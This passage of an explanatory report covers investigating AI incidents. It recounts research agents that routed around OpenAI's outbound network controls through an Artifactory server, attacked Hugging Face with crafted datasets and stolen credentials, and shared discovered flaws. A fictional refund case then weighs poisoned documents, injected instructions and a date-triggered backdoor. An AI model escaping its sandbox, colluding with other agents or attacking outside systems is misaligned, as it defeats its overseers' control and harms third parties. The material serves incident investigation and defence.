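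METR had less access than it recommends for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. In this case it could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, which drove most of the attack. Its remit did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so its findings mainly explain what the agents did during one week.

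In a footnote about their independence, the researchers wrote that their work depends on good relationships with companies and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected how they drafted the report and handled redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. It states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use it to improve support for future investigations.

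The reply is candid, and METR published findings that were uncomfortable for OpenAI, including the scale of the agents' cooperation. METR's account of July 7 to 13 therefore deserves considerable trust. The account of the missed warnings deserves less because it comes from OpenAI. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and outsiders can't see what it checked.

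### The part that network controls played

The agents could reach Hugging Face only because OpenAI's network controls failed. On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet, and the agent then connected through Artifactory. This server was allowed to contact outside systems because the pipeline used it to fetch packages, so it was also part of the network perimeter.

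In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI made an ordinary design mistake. He says it isolated the agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection, when it should have expected the sandbox to fail. He is right that this mattered more than any single flaw, because agents found a new route soon after OpenAI closed the old one. But his title goes too far, because the agents also found several previously unknown flaws and shared what they learned, and OpenAI's training had encouraged some of that behaviour.

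The network perimeter mattered less in the entry at Hugging Face, because the agents uploaded datasets through a service open to the public and exploited a fault in how the workers processed them. Network restrictions protected the code repositories until agents used a stolen credential to enrol their outside base in Hugging Face's private network, after which the restrictions no longer blocked it.

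The three categories suggested earlier for an incident catalogue, with network controls added, describe the case better than a choice between pipeline and perimeter:

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Agents already working inside a sandbox | A dataset uploaded with an exposed user token |
| Hostile or altered artifact | A replaced container image, with no evidence that any workload ran it | Datasets that made workers disclose files and run commands |
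| Permissions that allowed damage | A shared credential, later administrator access | Production credentials within reach of the workers |
| Network controls | Blocked direct connections but not the route through Artifactory | Accepted the uploads as normal, then accepted a machine with a stolen credential |

On July 19, agents used stolen cloud credentials to create new entry points from the internet to part of OpenAI's research systems. A cloud network's boundary is largely set by configuration, so anyone with enough permissions can change it, and investigators have to check how it was configured at each point in the incident.

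Network controls finally stopped the attack on Hugging Face. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access.

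## How does an investigator get from an alert to a cause?

Hugging Face's investigators at first guessed wrong about whose model had attacked them, because OpenAI held the evidence that could have identified it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their method for investigating AI incidents around the difficulty of reaching evidence that others hold. They advise investigators to establish first which evidence they can get access to, since this limits what they can later claim.

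### What each grade of access allows

| Access | Who typically has it | What they can collect | What their report can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (full) | The company that trained the model | Weights, checkpoints, training data and settings, as well as logs | A causal account that others can reproduce |
| Grey-box (partial) | A company that deploys someone else's model | Prompts, request logs, documents, tool calls and configuration | A partial reconstruction and a probable cause |
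| Black-box (outside) | A regulator or an outside response team | Inputs, outputs, timing and the version name the supplier reports | A pattern of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

An outside investigator can also query the service repeatedly or train a substitute model to imitate it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that nobody has yet worked out how to express the uncertainty of findings from a substitute.

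Real access is usually patchier than these grades suggest. The online shop fine-tuned its own model and runs it on its own servers, so it has the weights, fine-tuning data and logs, but not the base model's training data. A supplier that rents out a model has the weights but may never see its customers' documents or tool logs.

Full access does not guarantee an answer either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI, which had trained the model itself, could only suggest that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. Microsoft likewise warns incident responders that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect.

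### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers copy the most short-lived evidence first, following an internet guideline called RFC 3227. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from most to least volatile:

1. Accelerator memory, which holds the model's intermediate calculations on specialised chips. The next request may overwrite it.
2. The assembled input, meaning the full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents.
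3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The server's ordinary memory, including the state of the agent program.
5. Request and response logs.
6. The document store and its index.
7. Saved records of tool calls, and the agent's long-term memory.
8. Weights and checkpoints.
9. Training data and its lineage.

They advise investigators to start with the most volatile evidence they can reach. By Monday the shop cannot recover Saturday's accelerator memory or network traffic unless something recorded them at the time. It should therefore copy the servers' memory first, then the logs and documents. The weights can wait unless someone is about to overwrite them.

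The evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the victim to get. The assembled input shows exactly what the model was responding to, but it survives only if the operator was already saving it. Training data lasts for years and could show that someone poisoned the model, but it usually stays with the developer. An agent's written reasoning can also help. Public incident databases usually leave it out as too sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep it and give it to investigators on request.

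This problem is most serious when the cause lies in training. If the cause is an edited prompt, a bad document or an overly broad permission, the operator can hold the best evidence itself.

### Which evidence investigators know how to analyse

Possessing an artifact is of little use if nobody can interpret it. For FALC, their catalogue of the traces AI systems leave, Staeves and colleagues judged whether existing methods can answer particular questions from particular artifacts. These are the ratings most relevant to the shop:

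| Question | Methods of analysis |
|---|---|
| When did the abnormal behaviour begin? | Established |
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Established |
| What actions did the AI system take? | Established |
| Where did the training data come from? | Established |
| What state was the data in when the developer acquired it? | Existing methods need adapting |
| How would the data have affected the model? | New methods needed |
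| Which input led to the action? | New methods needed |

Investigators can obtain every artifact in the catalogue with existing techniques or adaptations of them, so the main obstacle is analysis. They can usually determine what an assistant did, but they have no established way to determine why, and influence estimates are too unreliable for this purpose.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they expect to change as methods improve. For now, an investigator who has established the dates, versions and actions can often test the remaining explanations by experiment, without interpreting the weights.

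### What the general frameworks add

Many security teams already have a plan for ordinary incidents. The third revision of NIST's SP 800-61, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), organises incident response under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It lists outcomes to achieve instead of the detailed procedures of earlier revisions, because procedures change too often and differ too much between organisations.

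Several of these outcomes apply to the shop unchanged. Its investigators should establish the sequence of events and the root cause, record their own actions, preserve the integrity and origin of the evidence, and check other systems for the same problem. But all seven of the guide's example incidents involve an attacker, and a team that looked only for one could close the refund case without finding a cause.

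CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells responders to copy the model's weights and the document index before containing an incident, keep the model's raw outputs, and try to reproduce the attack after a repair. It also warns that attackers may target the AI tools investigators use to read the evidence, and suggests running those tools in isolation.

Some of CoSAI's containment measures for an assistant with memory, such as resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, would destroy evidence if a team took them too early. Copying first prevents this loss, but the shop was right to make one exception to that rule and suspend the payment credential before it began its snapshot.

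Japan's AI Safety Institute considers frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for situations unique to AI, including decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. This criticism is fair for the analysis stage, but the advice on preserving evidence and keeping records works as well for a model as for any other software.

There is little evidence of how well any of these methods work in real AI investigations:

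- Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold. They illustrate it with a fictional firm and have not evaluated it on a set of real investigations.
- Staeves and colleagues tried FALC on one real case, the Uber crash, using the public file after the official investigation had ended.
- CoSAI's five case studies cover four attack techniques and the Capital One data breach. They could be good training material, but a known attack is an easier test than an unexplained alert.
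- Nelson and colleagues set general outcomes, so there is no fixed procedure to test.

Controlled replication has the strongest record, since Wang and colleagues used it on 96 reported incidents, but they worked from public reports and had no access to the companies' logs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists AI incident-response playbooks as work still to be done and ranks them third for cost-effectiveness. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage.

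### Six explanations for the refunds

The refund case shows how these steps work together. The details below are fictional, and all times are UTC. A "late" refund is one for an order more than 30 days old.

The shop's records show several changes on Friday, including two with similar names. The returns policy is a document that the assistant reads, and the refund policy is a set of rules that software enforces.

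| Time on Friday | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:20 | A new returns policy, digest c41f7702, goes live in the document store |
| 16:45 | Prompt 3e9046aa replaces the previous prompt |
| 17:40 | Refund policy 12 replaces policy 11 and removes the 30-day limit |
| 17:52 | Server B issues the first late refund |
| 18:05 | Server A loads the model folder with the altered chat template |

Server B loaded the altered template at 09:30 on Saturday. By Monday morning, the payment company had paid 312 late refunds under the assistant's key.

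Before reading further, the investigators write down what they would expect to find in the records if each explanation were true. This makes it harder to interpret them to fit a favourite theory later.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Changed model | More late refunds from a server after it loads the new files |
| Poisoned document | Requests for late refunds rise once the document goes live, in conversations that retrieved it |
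| Injected instruction | Late refunds follow text that tells the assistant to pay |
| Widened permission | The software refuses late refunds before the rule change and allows them afterwards |
| Stolen credential | Payments have no matching tool call, or come from an unfamiliar machine |
| Ordinary model error | The assistant was already requesting late refunds about as often in earlier weeks |

To test whether someone used a stolen key, the investigators compare the 312 payments with the tool log and match 305 of them by request identifier. A thief who used the key without the assistant would not have produced those log entries. The other seven payments came from server A within four minutes on Sunday, while the logging service was restarting. The assistant probably made them too, but a hostile program on that server could have used the key, so the investigators report those seven payments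 separately.

In the eight weeks before Friday's rule change, customers asked for 4,000 late refunds. The assistant tried to pay ten (0.25%), and policy 11 refused all ten. From the rule change until Monday morning, it paid 305 of 520 requests (59%). At the old rate, ordinary model error would account for only about one of those refunds.

**Changed model.** The weights have the same digest as in previous weeks. The altered template cannot have started the late refunds, because server B issued one 13 minutes before any server loaded the template. It also made little difference afterwards. While only server A had the new template, A paid 22 of 37 late requests (59%) and B paid 19 of 33 (58%).

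The refusals also help to rule out the new prompt. Between 15:20 and 17:40 on Friday, policy 11 refused 11 late refunds, more than in the previous eight weeks combined. Seven of those refusals came before the prompt changed at 16:45.

A changed model could still explain the incident, but only if someone had planted a backdoor that responds to a date. The model could then have behaved normally for eight weeks before misbehaving on Friday. The investigator can't rule this out from the logs and would need to run an experiment.

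The investigators check whether an injected instruction caused the refunds. Only 38 of the 305 logged refunds came from conversations with an attachment. The investigators read those attachments and search the customers' messages, and find no text directing the assistant to pay. The attachment for order 4471 was a photograph of a receipt. They also find nothing about refunds in the assistant's long-term memory, where a saved instruction could affect other customers.

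**Widened permission** only partly explains the records. No late refund went through before policy 12 removed the limit, and the software allowed all 305 under that version. But the assistant had begun requesting late refunds more than two hours before the limit was removed. Removing the limit alone would have let through about one late refund over the weekend.

**Poisoned document.** The new returns policy gives customers 120 days to return a purchase. The assistant retrieved it in all 305 conversations, and the rise in refused requests began when the policy went live. The prompt still contained the 30-day rule, but the assistant often followed the 120-day limit instead.

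The most likely account is therefore that the document led the assistant to request late refunds and the rule change let the payments through. Such combinations are common, so Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, including a developer's choices, the information and tools available to an agent, and the agent's own errors.

The document may have been uploaded by mistake rather than poisoned. Its version history shows that an employee's account uploaded it from her usual laptop, and she told investigators she had chosen the wrong draft. The engineer who published policy 12 wrote in the change note that the 30-day limit no longer matched the returns policy. If both explanations are right, one mistaken upload led to both changes, and nobody attacked the shop.

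### A controlled replication

The records point to the document, but something else may have changed at 15:20 without leaving a log entry. To test this, the engineers rebuild the assistant from the snapshot on an isolated server with a fake payment system. They use Saturday's model files, prompt, refund policy and date, along with the original conversation about order 4471.

They run the assistant 15 times with the new returns policy and 15 times with the old one. Wang and colleagues define the effect of a suspected cause as the difference between two harm rates:

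effect = P(harm, with the cause) − P(harm, without the cause)

Because the investigator decides when the cause is present, other events cannot explain the difference, although in a log they could. "Harm" here means that the fake payment system paid the refund, whatever the assistant said it had done.

| Returns policy | Refund paid | No refund | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (120 days) | 9 | 6 | 60% |
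| Old (30 days) | 0 | 15 | 0% |

The estimated effect is 60 percentage points. To find out how easily chance could produce such a result, the engineers use Fisher's exact test. If the document made no difference, the nine harmful runs could have fallen anywhere among the 30. There are 14,307,150 ways to choose nine runs from 30, and in 5,005 of them all nine are among the runs with the new document:

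p = 5,005 / 14,307,150 ≈ 0.00035

Chance would therefore produce a result this extreme about once in 2,900 experiments. The test is one-sided because the engineers asked only whether the new document increases harm. If they had tested all six explanations this way, there would have been six chances for a false alarm. A simple, cautious correction is to multiply p by six, which gives 0.0021 and leaves the conclusion unchanged.

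Fifteen clean runs do not prove that the harm rate with the old document is zero. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives this 95% upper limit after n runs without harm:

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For 15 runs the limit is 3.84 / 18.84, or about 20%. If the true rate were 20%, the assistant would pass 15 runs in a row about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵). Thirty clean runs would lower the limit to about 11%. The 60% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 80%.

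A 20% limit is low enough to dismiss the date-triggered backdoor as the explanation for the weekend. If a backdoor had caused refunds in 59% of cases without the document's help, the chance of seeing none in 15 runs with Saturday's date would be about two in a million. But this evidence doesn't show that the assistant is safe, since it might still pay one late refund in five. The eight weeks of logs give a much lower estimate of the ordinary error rate, although they come from the earlier prompt and template.

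The comparison is fair only if the document is the only difference between the two conditions. The engineers should check that the files, tools and prompts otherwise match, and build both document indexes with the same software and settings. Wang and colleagues found that no control passed such a check in seven of the replications that reproduced the harm, so part of the measured difference may have had another cause.

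The engineers should also test with the model that was running that weekend. In a reconstruction of the Replit incident, other models deleted the customer records, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did not delete them in any of 60 runs. A team that tested only that model could have ruled out the true cause.

In a further test, of the rule change, the engineers keep the new returns policy but restore refund policy 11. The assistant requests the refund in eight of 15 runs, and the software refuses all eight. The number of runs matters less here because the 30-day check is ordinary code, which anyone can read and which gives the same answer every time.

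### What a rebuild can't show

The experiment shows that, given the rest of the weekend's setup, the new document was enough to make the assistant pay late refunds in many runs. It does not show that the document caused Saturday's late refunds. An attachment with a planted instruction might also have produced nine refunds in 15 runs, but it would not explain the weekend's refunds, because nobody sent such an attachment that weekend.

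The log for order 4471 links the experiment to Saturday's events because it shows that the assistant retrieved document c41f7702 before it requested the refund. The shop needs this log as well as the experiment, which shows only what the document can do.

Even together, they do not establish the cause of every refund, because about one of the 305 would have happened anyway at the ordinary error rate, and nobody can tell which.

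A failed replication would not have ruled out the document as the cause either. Eleven of the replications that failed at first for Wang and colleagues needed a product detail that the original report had left out. Unlike outside researchers, the shop can replay the actual conversation against a saved copy of the system.

### How to write the finding

A single confidence rating for the whole incident would hide which claims are well supported and which are doubtful. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's fictional firm grades each claim as high, medium or low confidence, mainly according to who could examine the evidence. The shop should do the same but also state the evidence for each grade, because good access to the evidence can still produce a weak result.

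| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant issued 305 late refunds | Its tool log matches the payment company's list | High |
| The new returns policy led it to request nearly all of them | Refused requests rose when the document went live; 9 of 15 runs against 0 of 15 | High |
| Refund policy 12 let the payments through | No late refund before the change; policy 11 refused every request in the tests | High |
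| The assistant also issued the seven unlogged refunds | They came from its server and used its key, but have no tool log | Medium |
| The employee uploaded the draft by mistake | Her account of events, and a sign-in from her usual laptop | Medium |
| Why the assistant preferred the document to its prompt | No reliable method of finding out | Not established |

The summary for managers might read: "We have high confidence that an incorrect returns policy caused the assistant to request late refunds, and that removing the 30-day limit allowed them. We have medium confidence that the upload was accidental. We found no evidence of an attacker, but we cannot fully account for seven payments."

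The report should define "high", for example as a probability of at least 90%. It should also give a separate rating for any conclusion that depends on several claims. If three independent claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%.

Finally, the report should list the evidence the investigators could not examine. For the shop, this includes the training data of the base model and the conversations that were open on server B when it restarted at 09:20 on Monday. The shop had suspended the payment credential eight minutes earlier, so the lost conversations could not have led to refunds after that, but they might have contained requests that would help explain earlier refunds.
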